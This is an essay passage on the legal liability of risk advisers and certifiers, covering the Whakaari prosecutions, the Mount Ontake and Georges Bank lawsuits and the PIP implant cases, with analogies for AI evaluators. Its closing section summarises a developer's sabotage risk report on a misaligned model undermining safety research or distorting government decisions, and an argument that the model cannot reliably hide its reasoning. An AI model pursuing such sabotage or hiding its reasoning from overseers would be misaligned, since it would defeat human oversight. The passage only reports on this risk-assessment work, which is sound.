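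The consultancy argued that its duty covered risks from its own actions, such as visiting the site, but not risks from its advice. The District Court refused to dismiss the charge, and the consultancy pleaded guilty. In August 2024 the court fined it NZ$70,000, much reduced because the consultancy could not afford more. It then appealed against the conviction, arguing that it had pleaded guilty only because the judge had misread the law.

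Justice Grau dismissed the appeal in 2025. According to MinterEllison's *High Court decision* (2025), she held that section 36(2) protects people whom a business's work may affect, even if they never come near its workplace. Under a narrower reading, a business could have escaped liability by not doing work it had agreed to do. MinterEllison concludes that she essentially rejected the distinction between work activity and work product. It adds that the distinction would have been unfair here, because it would have made the client liable for the accident but not the consultant whose plan never arrived.

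Section 30 of the Act limits this wide duty by requiring a business to act only as far as it can influence and control the matter. Safe Business Solutions could write the plan, but it could not stop vehicles on somebody else's site, so the law did not require it to. This was close to the argument that WorkSafe had made and lost in 2022, except that Justice Grau applied the limit when asking whether the consultancy had breached its duty, not whether it owed one.

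Her ruling came from a higher court than the 2022 dismissals, so a District Court judge could no longer safely dismiss a charge on Judge Thomas's reasoning. The ruling did not revive the old charges, and WorkSafe generally has only twelve months to lay new ones, but a court would ask different questions if the same thing happened again. Neither GNS nor the emergency agency could simply order tourists off Whakaari, but both could control what they told the public, and GNS could control who saw its maps. A prosecutor would argue that publishing the maps was practicable and cheap, which is roughly what Judge Thomas concluded about sharing the assessments with pilots.

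GNS would still have a better defence than the consultancy, Safe Business Solutions, which had promised a client a specific document and never delivered it. GNS did issue its bulletins, and each of the last three contained a warning. The 2025 ruling does not settle whether an adviser breaches its duty by publishing a warning that readers can easily mistake for reassurance.

Another case shows that an adviser can have a duty and still meet it. RDAgritech, a geotechnical firm, assessed the rockfall danger on a remote road in Fiordland, where a worker from another company later died. WorkSafe thought the firm's report was flawed. *Important lessons for PCBUs*, by the New Zealand law firm Duncan Cotterill, reports that in 2024 Judge Walsh criticised the distinction between activity and product and said that an adviser who never visits a workplace may still owe a duty to people there. But he dismissed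 the charge because RDAgritech had meant its report as a basis for further discussion and the client had ignored or rebuffed its attempts to discuss it, so the firm could not reasonably have done more.

Advisers in New Zealand therefore have good reason to follow up their advice and keep a record that they did. An AI evaluator who sent a developer a troubling result, heard nothing, and then pressed for an answer would be in a similar position to RDAgritech. An evaluator who noticed the problem and promised a further test but never ran it would look more like Safe Business Solutions.

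The law may change again, as the government planned to reform the 2015 Act. Webb reported in *Workplace fatalities* that Parliament was expected to pass the changes in early 2026. A High Court ruling in March 2026, *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (Courts of New Zealand, 2026), also dealt with the Act, but it concerned the personal duties of a port company's officer, not those of an adviser.

### The inquest and the loss of monitoring

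Coroner Marcus Elliott opened the inquest in October 2025. Its second phase, in 2026, covered how the authorities regulated the tours and how people communicated the risk, which are questions the criminal courts never reached. Paul Quinn, the former chair of White Island Tours, told the inquest that WorkSafe should have been the "first cab off the rank" for prosecution. The audits partly support his complaint, though his own company had pleaded guilty.

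A hazards expert appointed by the court went beyond criticising the communication and said that nobody should take tourists onto Whakaari, because steam eruptions can come with little or no warning and protective gear cannot make the tours safe. If that is right, clearer bulletins would have helped only partly. The bulletins reported changes in the volcano's behaviour, but the 2016 eruption had shown that people could die there even when nothing had changed. A former operator told the inquest that he would probably have stopped tours after 2016 if he had known then what he knows now.

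Scientists have lost one source of information about Whakaari. Whakaari Management had let GNS keep instruments on the island for free under an unwritten agreement, but it withdrew permission after WorkSafe laid its charges. In October 2022 GNS was still planning to return and repair its equipment, but by February 2025 it had not been able to, and its ground monitoring had ended. It has since relied on cameras, satellite images and flights, as in GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island activity limited to steam and gas emissions* (2025).

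The lack of data has affected the alert level too. When GNS once lowered it to 2, GeoNet explained that the level reflected both the volcano's activity and scientists' uncertainty, because they had no real-time readings from the island. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell how much of it is due to activity and how much to uncertainty. GNS raised the level again when Whakaari erupted ash in October 2026 and lowered it in early November, when the eruption ended, according to SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026).

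## Lawsuits against government forecasters: Mount Ontake and the Georges Bank storm

Judges in Japan and the United States have examined official forecasts more closely than New Zealand's criminal courts examined the Whakaari bulletins. In both countries, bereaved families sued the government for compensation. The trial judges found that officials had been careless, but the government won both cases on appeal.

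### The alert level on Mount Ontake

Mount Ontake, a volcano in central Japan, erupted at 11.52 a.m. on Saturday 27 September 2014, when the autumn leaves were starting to turn and many climbers were near the summit. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, making it Japan's worst volcanic disaster since the Second World War, according to Jiji Press' *Victims of Mt. Ontake Eruption Remembered 11 Years On* (2025).

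The Japan Meteorological Agency had Ontake at alert level 1, the lowest of five, then labeled "normal". Level 2 would have been a formal warning to keep away from the crater. The agency's written criteria for moving from level 1 to level 2 included 50 or more volcanic earthquakes (small earthquakes under the volcano) in a day and an increase in volcanic tremor, a more continuous shaking, to six or more episodes a day. According to a note on the list, the criteria were a guide and staff should judge from all the data together.

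Instruments recorded 52 volcanic earthquakes on 10 September and 85 the next day, and the number then fell. Between 14 and 24 September they recorded five low-frequency earthquakes, which vibrate more slowly than ordinary ones and have the same cause as tremor. On 17 September staff emailed several professors that they did not intend to raise the alert level unless something else changed. None of the professors objected.

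At a weekly review on 25 September, someone pointed out that the ground seemed to be moving outwards from the summit, as if the mountain were swelling. Two satellite positioning stations had moved 7 millimetres in a month. But the station nearest the summit had moved only 2 millimetres, and not outwards. One of the other two had also moved almost 7 millimetres in the same weeks of 2013. The staff could not distinguish the movement from measurement noise and stayed at level 1. The instruments recorded no tremor until the day of the eruption, two days later.

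### The families' claim

The families of five victims sued in January 2017. The Japan Times (2017) noted that lawsuits over the agency's responsibility for forecasting eruptions were rare in Japan, despite the country's many natural disasters. By the time of the appeal, 32 claimants were seeking 376 million yen from the national government and Nagano prefecture, based on 30 million yen for each death and 3 million for each injured survivor. Under Japanese law, the state must pay if an official unlawfully harms someone, deliberately or carelessly, while doing official work. The families argued that the criterion of 50 earthquakes was binding, so the agency should have raised the alert to level 2 by the early morning of 12 September.

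In July 2022 the Matsumoto branch of Nagano District Court ruled that the agency's staff had breached their duty of care by staying at level 1 without properly considering data that might point to an eruption. The families still lost, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. The court found that even if the agency had raised the level, nobody would have restricted access to the summit in time.

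The court found the forecasters careless only over the meeting of 25 September, which left less than two days to close the summit, whereas a warning on 12 September would have left two weeks. In the court's view, a warning on the later date would have come too late to help. The families argued that climbers would have heard of a higher alert level at the trailhead or from the mountain huts, and that some might well have turned back without a formal closure.

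On 21 October 2024 the Tokyo High Court rejected the appeal and overturned the finding of carelessness. In their judgment, available from the Courts of Japan, the judges agreed with the families that volcano warnings exist to protect the lives of individuals near the crater, not merely to inform the public. But they also held that setting an alert level requires expert judgement, and that a decision is unlawful only if it is markedly unreasonable given the volcanology of the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the staff's work. Japan's Ministry of Justice also highlights this test in its summary of the case.

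Ontake's history helped the agency's case. Before the 2007 eruption, instruments recorded 164 earthquakes in one day, and tremor began about two months ahead. In 1988 and 1992 the daily count passed 50, but no eruption followed. The judges accepted that these few cases did not amount to a scientific law, but thought that staff with so little data could reasonably use them.

The judges also relied on the professors' silence. One professor testified that the email had struck him as not quite right, but that he had not known enough to argue. The court took this as evidence that experts at the time would not generally have expected an eruption. An outside expert with a vague doubt has good reason to put it in writing, because a court may otherwise treat the expert's silence as support.

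The judges said that the staff could well have raised the alert level at the meeting of 25 September, but that staying at level 1 was not markedly unreasonable. A warning had to rest on scientific observations that gave reason to expect a dangerous event, and being unable to rule out a slight swelling of the mountain was not enough. The judges also deleted the lower court's remark that the staff had discussed the data for only 15 to 20 minutes, because the length of a discussion does not in itself show whether the decision was reasonable.

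The families also sued Nagano prefecture because its seismometer at the summit was out of order when the volcano erupted. The High Court held that the prefecture owed climbers no duty to maintain the seismometer. Under the law, local governments were only expected to make an effort to provide monitoring equipment, and the judges held that installing a seismometer did not create a stricter duty to keep it working.

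The families took the case to Japan's Supreme Court, where it was still pending in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

### A lawful decision that may have been a poor one

The families in the Mount Ontake case complained that the staff had ignored the climbing season. The judges answered that the warning system already assumes people are near the crater, so their number should hardly affect the alert level. Under the cost-loss rule, however, the number of people is essential because it determines how much loss a warning could prevent.

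A rough calculation suggests that raising the alert to level 2 would have been worthwhile. The daily earthquake count had passed 50 in 1988, 1992 and 2007, and an eruption had followed once. Three cases can't establish a probability, but they don't suggest a negligible one. At 800,000 euros per life, the value Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, 63 deaths amount to a loss of about 50 million euros. If the chance of an eruption killing that many people was 1 in 20, keeping people away from the crater would have been worth up to 2.5 million euros, which is probably more than a few weeks' closure would have cost.

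The High Court could still be right, because it had to decide whether competent staff could have reached the decision, not whether the decision was the best one. Winning on that test therefore does not show that an agency's warning policy is good.

### The Georges Bank storm

At noon on Friday 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Hyannis in Massachusetts for Georges Bank, a fishing ground far out in the Atlantic. The crews had listened to the National Weather Service, which predicted good weather in its broadcasts at 11 that morning and at 5 and 11 that night. The first gale warning, for winds of 30 to 40 knots, came at 5 a.m. on Saturday. The boats were already in winds that strong, and the wind's direction kept them from turning back.

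By late morning the Sea Fever was in winds of over 70 knots and waves 30 to 40 feet high. The Fairwind flipped end over end and sank, and only one of its four crew members survived. The sea also swept a man off the Sea Fever.

A ship had apparently damaged the government's weather buoy on Georges Bank that summer. Its wind readings were still unreliable after limited repairs, so the national weather centre stopped sending them to forecasters from 9 September. The government planned to replace the buoy, but one replacement drifted away and would not be ready until January, and another drifted away for good. Nobody tried to repair the original again.

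In *Brown v. United States* (1984), heard in the US District Court for Massachusetts, the families argued that the government had negligently failed to maintain the buoy. According to a US Department of Justice brief, their expert testified that a storm warning should have gone out on 21 November and that the missing buoy data was critical to the error. The captain testified that he would have turned back if he had heard a warning. Judge Tauro held the government liable for the deaths of three fishermen and awarded damages to their representatives.

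### The discretionary function exception

The US government can be sued only where Congress has agreed to it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims over officials' carelessness, but its discretionary function exception excludes claims over a "discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved was abused". The fishermen's families sued under a separate law for accidents at sea, and the appeal court applied the same exception.

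Judge Tauro thought the exception did not apply. He reasoned that setting up a forecasting system might involve policy, but once the system existed and sailors relied on it, "the time for policy judgments was past". On this view, leaving a buoy broken was poor maintenance, not a policy decision.

In *Honour Brown v. United States of America* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award. The judges were not sure that the evidence supported the finding of negligence, but they assumed for the sake of argument that it did and held that the government still did not have to pay.

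The appeals judges' main objection was that Judge Tauro's reasoning had no limit. Every public service exists to benefit someone, and its users rely on it. If reliance alone created a duty of care, the discretionary function exception would protect the government only from people who did not use its services. Families could also complain that the forecasters had too few buoys, slow computers or too few staff, and judges would end up deciding how much the country should spend on weather forecasts.

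The judges also thought forecasting was especially unsuited to such lawsuits. They called a forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability" and noted that many forecasts fail. If even a few of the people harmed by failed forecasts found a persuasive expert, they reasoned, the cost to the public would be enormous.

The families' best precedent was *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which the US Supreme Court held that the government could be liable for carelessly letting a lighthouse's light go out. The Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but it had chosen to do so and listed the light in an official guide for sailors. With the light out, a sailor who trusted the guide would think that no rocks were near.

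The First Circuit distinguished the two cases by what the government had told people. The lighthouse was itself a message to sailors, and that message was false when the light was out. The government had never told the fishermen that a working buoy was measuring the wind on Georges Bank. They relied on the forecast, which drew on many sources. Judge Pettine, writing separately, said that a body that invites people to rely on a particular part of a service must take care to keep that part working. He agreed with the reversal because the fishermen had relied on the forecast, not on the buoy.

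The distinction is sound, but it gives forecasters a reason to say little about their methods. The Weather Service had a policy of not announcing changes in the data behind its forecasts, so the crews could not know that the wind readings from their destination were missing. The judges called this policy "a highly reasonable choice". An evaluator who says only that a model is low-risk may likewise be safer legally than one who names the tests and then skips one, although the detailed report is much more useful to a developer.

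American judges have disagreed about how far such protection should go. In 1985 another appeals court ruled that once the Coast Guard marked an underwater hazard with a buoy, it had to do so adequately, even if that meant two or three buoys. The First Circuit answered that under that rule, an official who could afford only one buoy might place none, to avoid being sued.

The Supreme Court declined to review *Brown* in 1987, and the decision has lasted. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, followed it and gave the danger of over-warning as one reason to treat forecasts as policy decisions. It had already protected the Weather Service from a claim that it should have warned of rip currents. The policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thinks that the same precedents would probably protect other scientific forecasters in the United States, according to KQED's *What Can We Learn from the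 Italian Earthquake Trial?*

Private advisers cannot use the exception, so an American evaluator outside government could face a claim that a court would dismiss at once if a federal agency had done the same work.

### Advisers to the British government

Britain has no equivalent of the American exception, but it gives some financial protection to scientists who sit on official advisory committees. Understanding Uncertainty's *More lessons from L'Aquila* quotes an older version of the government's code of practice for these committees. The code says lawsuits against individual members are "very exceptional", but members may be personally liable for fraudulent or negligent statements that cause others loss. The government promises to cover civil claims against members who acted honestly and took reasonable care. The code also says new committees should make sure such an indemnity is in place.

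The promised indemnity does not cover a member whom a court finds negligent, which is when an adviser would most want protection. A member who was not negligent would normally win a negligence case anyway. The indemnity also covers only civil liability, so it would not have protected the L'Aquila scientists from a criminal trial. Its main value is probably to reassure people who might otherwise refuse to serve. A careful adviser would want the government to promise in writing to pay for a lawyer as soon as a claim arrives, before anyone knows whether she was negligent.

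Families may prefer to sue the public body. In English law, a public body, like a private person, must not carelessly injure people but usually has no duty to protect them from a danger it did not create. A duty can arise if it takes responsibility for a particular person's safety, controls the source of the danger or makes matters worse.

The UK Supreme Court applied these rules in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police officers attended a crash on an icy road, put out a warning sign and took it away when they left. Soon afterwards, another crash on the ice killed a driver. The court held that the police owed him no duty because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

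A false reassurance like the one at L'Aquila can leave people worse off than silence would have, so an English judge could more easily find that an adviser owed a duty over it than over a failure to warn. The victims would still have to show that they had relied on it.

False alarms are harder to sue over. In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a man who ran bungee jumps from a crane claimed that careless advice from a government safety inspector had led local councils to stop his business. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed him no duty of care. The judges worried that inspectors who feared such claims would become too hesitant to protect the public.

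### Judgement and procedure

These cases suggest that forecasters are fairly safe from liability when they misjudge a risk, but less safe when they fail to follow their own procedures, especially procedures that other people rely on. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the US Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had given their baby the disease. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required. Officials have no discretion to ignore a specific rule, so the exception for discretionary decisions could not protect them if the allegation was true.

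Without such a rule, a case can go the other way. Quimbee's *Limar Shipping v. United States* summarizes an American case in which a ship ran aground in Boston Harbor after its pilot used a government chart that gave the wrong depth. The chart was misleading, like the dark lighthouse, but no regulation required the army's engineers to survey the harbour to a stricter standard, so the trial court held that the exception protected the government. In a case involving a similar failure, New Zealand's High Court upheld the conviction of a safety consultancy that never wrote a promised traffic plan.

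The distinction depends partly on how a court describes the failure. Judge Tauro saw the Georges Bank buoy as a broken machine that should have been repaired, while the appeal judges saw a decision about how to spend limited money. Both descriptions were accurate. The agency had planned to replace the buoy, but no rule set a deadline, and it had never promised fishermen that the buoy would work.

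Ontake is a harder test because the agency had set a numerical threshold and the volcano had exceeded it. The families argued that the agency had failed to follow its own procedure. They said that many of the staff were not expert volcanologists, and that the list of criteria existed so that different people would reach the same decision from the same data. The High Court relied on the note, which said that the criteria were only a guide, so in effect the agency's procedure was to exercise judgement.

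The judges held that even with the note, once the count passed 50, the staff had to watch the volcano closely and look at the other data before deciding. They had done so and had consulted the professors. If they had seen the count of 52 and done nothing, the note would probably not have protected them.

After the eruption, the agency deleted the note, and any one of the listed signs now requires level 2. The judges refused to apply the new rule to 2014 because the agency had based it on what it learned from the eruption. If staff failed to raise the level in the same circumstances today, the families would have a much stronger case because the staff would have broken a fixed rule.

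This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to write "guide only" on every threshold. Climbers would be safer with the fixed rule, even though it would have produced false alarms in 1988 and 1992, because staff can't set it aside when each new sign is slightly ambiguous. The agency chose the fixed rule even though it increased the agency's legal exposure.

An AI evaluator has the same choice when it decides in advance what to do about a worrying test score. Depending on the law that governs the evaluator, a court could enforce "We will tell the government within two days if a model passes this test" more easily than "we will consider telling the government", and the first promise is also much more useful to the government. An evaluator that wants to keep some discretion can commit to reporting the score and leave open only what the score means.

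## The PIP breast implants and the liability of a private certifier

The agencies that missed the Georges Bank storm and the Ontake eruption were public, but many AI evaluators are private, and some take fees from the companies whose models they assess. The closest parallel in the courts involves TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, and Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker that paid TÜV to certify it. From late 2002, PIP filled implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel. French courts have held TÜV liable to thousands of women, while German courts have dismissed the claims against it.

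### What the certifier checked

A 1993 EU directive required medical devices to carry the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules. For breast implants the manufacturer also needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess such products. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body.

In 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and checking implants), and it renewed the approval three times. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, so TÜV also had to examine the design file. PIP submitted the file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a certificate on 15 March, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

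TÜV Rheinland never tested PIP's implants, and says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that EU rules required it only to certify the quality system. It acted as PIP's certifier on 16 occasions between 1997 and 2010, according to the Observatoire des Contentieux du Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Responsabilité médicale et produits de santé défectueux* (2025). PIP knew when the auditors were coming and had its staff hide the drums of home-made gel. It also deleted computer records of its purchases of unapproved gel.

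The certificate therefore meant that PIP had procedures that would produce a compliant implant if followed. Surgeons took the CE mark to mean more. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes Mario Ceravolo, who represented Italian cosmetic doctors: "We were tricked by a product that carried the CE label". TÜV's lawyer, Olivier Gutkès, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that TÜV had never tested the implants or stamped a CE mark on them, because that was not its job. He was right about the division of work, but a patient could not tell from the mark whether anyone outside PIP had ever opened an implant.

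French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants tended to rupture early, the health ministry advised women to have them removed. Estimates of the number of women affected range from 100,000 to 400,000. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

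The women had few others to sue besides TÜV, which was still in business and could pay. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance did not cover women treated outside France. Courthouse News reported that the EU's top court allowed this limit. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2020 that the health regulator had not been negligent, because it had no grounds for alarm before December 2009.

### Schmitt and the duty to notice

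Elisabeth Schmitt, a German pensioner whose PIP implants had to be removed, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body and whether the directive made that body liable to patients. The EU court answered in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* in February 2017.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether a careless one must compensate patients (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*). The court also held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. However, a notified body that has evidence that a device may not comply must take all necessary steps to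 investigate.

A certifier had to examine purchase records only if there was a warning sign, but the clearest warning sign at PIP was in its purchase records.

The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no warning sign that should have led TÜV to do more. In 2020 it accepted that the German rules on notified bodies protect patients, so a careless certifier could owe them compensation. Claimants still had to prove carelessness, and none did. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last of which became final in 2023, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

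### The French rulings

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable to about 1,600 women and several distributors. In July 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation quashed that ruling in 2018 because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved gel, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

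PIP's purchase records would have revealed the fraud. PIP had hidden its purchases of the wrong gel but had not invented purchases of the approved one, a brand called Nusil. In 2004 it bought no Nusil, yet it made about 20,000 implants, which at roughly 300 grams each needed about six tonnes of the gel.

TÜV argued that finding the shortage would have been complicated, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel from many raw materials, work out how much each model used and allow for old stock. It also said that up to 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers'. These points are fair for a small shortfall but much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel. The auditors had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits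 from November 2004 onwards.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been careless. The judges accepted that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly, which justified a surprise visit. PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. Asking the Nusil supplier about quantities would also have shown that something was wrong. This solves the puzzle in *Schmitt* because the warning sign was in records TÜV's auditors had already opened. On this evidence, the French courts had the stronger argument.

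TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts found TÜV to be a victim of PIP's fraud. That doesn't clear TÜV, since a certifier can be deceived and also careless.

The same reasoning may apply to an AI evaluator who obtains a developer's records for one purpose. If the developer says it removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, but the file list she obtained includes them, it will be a poor defence to say that she was only checking the dates.

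### Dates and damages

The courts disagreed about when TÜV's liability began. In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud started. Three months later a Paris court chose September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, although the purchases had stopped in 2004. The Cour de cassation found both dates inconsistent with the courts' own findings and sent the cases to the Lyon Court of Appeal.

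TÜV can be responsible only for harm that a competent audit would have prevented. If a competent auditor would first have noticed the problem in November 2004, a woman who received her implants in 2003 may have no claim against TÜV for them, even though they contained the same gel as later implants.

Women also had to prove that their implants were the certified model. The Aix-en-Provence court of appeal accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 whose documents did not show this (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It upheld provisional payments of 3,000 euros each for anxiety. In February 2023 the same court awarded 13 women an average of 16,555 euros, with the largest award above 37,000 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023).

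The payments for anxiety are unusual by English standards. In another of its May 2023 rulings, the Cour de cassation held that the women had suffered harm from living with uncertainty and a higher risk of complications. In 2007, English judges refused to compensate workers who feared illness after asbestos exposure but were not yet ill. So in France, careless advice about a risk can lead to liability even if the feared harm never occurs.

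In January 2024 a court in Nanterre ordered TÜV to pay more than 10 million euros to 605 of roughly 1,300 claimants, most of them British (Implant Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024). In rulings of 31 January and 5 June 2024, the Cour de cassation confirmed that the certifier could be liable. *Product Liability and Safety* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) still cites these rulings as the current position.

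### Advice relied on by outsiders

The women had no contract with TÜV. English and American judges have long had to decide when careless advisers are liable to people they have no contract with, mostly in cases about lost money.

In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. They gave the importer 32 copies, knowing it would show them to lenders. One lender relied on a copy and lost its money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for carelessness. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud if they had certified something they did not really believe or know.

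English law extended liability for advice in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so the agency's bank asked the client's bank. The client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but the client went bust and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an adviser can owe a duty of care without a contract if he takes on responsibility for his advice, knowing that someone will reasonably rely on it. The agency still lost the case, because the client's bank had given its reply "without responsibility".

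*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited that duty according to the purpose of the advice. Caparo bought a company after reading its audited accounts, which allegedly showed a profit when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because a company audit exists to help shareholders as a group supervise the managers, not to help anyone choose investments. An adviser owes the duty only if they know that their statement will reach a particular person or an identifiable class of people, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that this person or class is likely to rely on it.

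Under these rules, an AI evaluator who writes to a hospital about whether a model is fit for the hospital's use is in much the same position as the bank, and a disclaimer would matter a great deal. An investor who loses money after reading the evaluator's public report would probably fail in a claim, as Caparo did. Many American states would allow claims by a small group of readers the evaluator meant to guide, but not by everyone who downloaded the report.

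English courts treat physical injury differently from the financial loss in *Caparo*. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified that a home-built aeroplane was fit to fly, and it crashed, injuring a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger had not relied on the certificate in any ordinary sense, but the plane could not lawfully have flown without it. PIP's patients were in a similar position, so an English court might well have found that a certifier owed them a duty. *Caparo* is therefore not a safe defence for an evaluator whose approval is a legal condition of releasing something that can hurt people.

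### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer works best between businesses, when the reader sees it before relying on the advice and the only possible loss is financial. *Hedley Byrne* had all these features. A disclaimer is weaker against an ordinary person with little choice. In *Smith v Eric Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed an unsupported chimney, which later collapsed. The buyer had paid for the valuation through the lender, and both the lender and the surveyor had disclaimed responsibility. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable, because the surveyor knew that the buyer would probably rely on his work and could hardly afford another survey.

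A business in Britain cannot use a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a disclaimer does not protect someone who lies.

A clear statement of what the adviser checked is more useful than a general disclaimer. If TÜV had stated, "We audited the factory's procedures and have not tested any implants," surgeons would have known what they needed to know, and it would have been less reasonable to rely on TÜV for the contents of an implant. The statement would not have excused the auditors for missing what was in the records they did check.

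### When the inspected company pays

TÜV had little reason to look for problems. PIP could have taken its business to another notified body if TÜV had been too demanding, and TÜV might have lost nothing by being lax, since patients were not its customers. The French court did not say in its judgment that money influenced TÜV's auditors, who may simply have been careless.

The contract can also make it harder for outsiders to check the certifier's work. The French medical journal Prescrire published a complaint that GMED, another notified body, had refused to hand over safety data because its contract required it to keep its client's secrets.

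The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

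AI evaluators that refuse fees, as METR does, still have a conflict of interest. Developers can withhold access, so the evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### For and against liability

The main argument for liability is that it gives the certifier a reason to take care when its customer does not. The precautions at PIP were cheap. If the average award of 16,555 euros were typical, compensating the 13,456 women whom the Aix court accepted would cost about 223 million euros. Under the cost-loss rule, a surprise visit that cost 10,000 euros would be worth making if it had more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of preventing that loss. A certifier that bears none of the loss will still see the visit as a waste of money, and its client may too.

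Liability also compensates people whom the mark misled. BreakingNews.ie's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, says court* reports that TÜV's lawyers call the company a scapegoat, chosen by claimants because it is solvent. This objection has some merit, because PIP committed the fraud, and making the certifier pay for all of the harm turns it into the manufacturer's insurer. The victims' lawyer Olivier Aumaître estimated the total at six billion euros, based on 400,000 women at 15,000 euros each (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2018), which no company could cover from audit fees.

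Certifiers might respond to liability by leaving the market or refusing the riskiest clients, who most need inspecting. The House of Lords relied partly on this argument in *The Nicholas H* (1995), when it held that a ship inspector's employer owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost when a cracked ship sank after the inspector let it sail. But TÜV Rheinland has continued to certify medical devices since the French rulings, so the fear that certifiers will leave the market looks exaggerated, at least for a large company.

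The more serious worry is that liability could make evaluators defensive. A certifier's lawyer reading the PIP rulings might advise auditors to open fewer files, since TÜV lost because of records its own staff had checked. An AI evaluator could likewise narrow its tests, fill its reports with qualifications or call every model dangerous. The conviction of the safety consultancy in New Zealand shows that a court can also punish an adviser for not doing work it promised, but a court can do little about work the adviser avoided promising.

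Rules about what a certifier must check address that problem better than lawsuits do. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, so a certifier can no longer protect itself by not inspecting. But too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter rules in time, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to keep devices on the market.

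Legislators could reduce the threat of ruinous claims by capping a careless certifier's liability or by requiring insurance, which some people have also proposed for AI auditors. The cap would have to be high enough that a surprise visit costs the certifier less than the expected liability from skipping it. Nothing in the PIP case suggests that the cap would need to be close to six billion euros.

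## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

In a risk report, an AI developer argues that its models are safe enough and sums up the danger in a phrase such as "very low". People can read too much into that phrase, just as surgeons took the CE mark on PIP's breast implants to mean more than TÜV had checked. Anthropic has published several of these reports since October 2025, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed parts of them. METR grades Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions, so its reviews give outsiders some idea of how much evidence supports each rating.

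### The pilot report of 2025

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It estimated the risk that Claude Opus 4 or a similar model would be misaligned, meaning that it would act against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to disaster, including a model undermining safety research and a model distorting decisions inside a government, and rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

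Their argument relied heavily on Opus 4's weaknesses. They argued that it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes and could not reliably hide its reasoning on them. They also thought it unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

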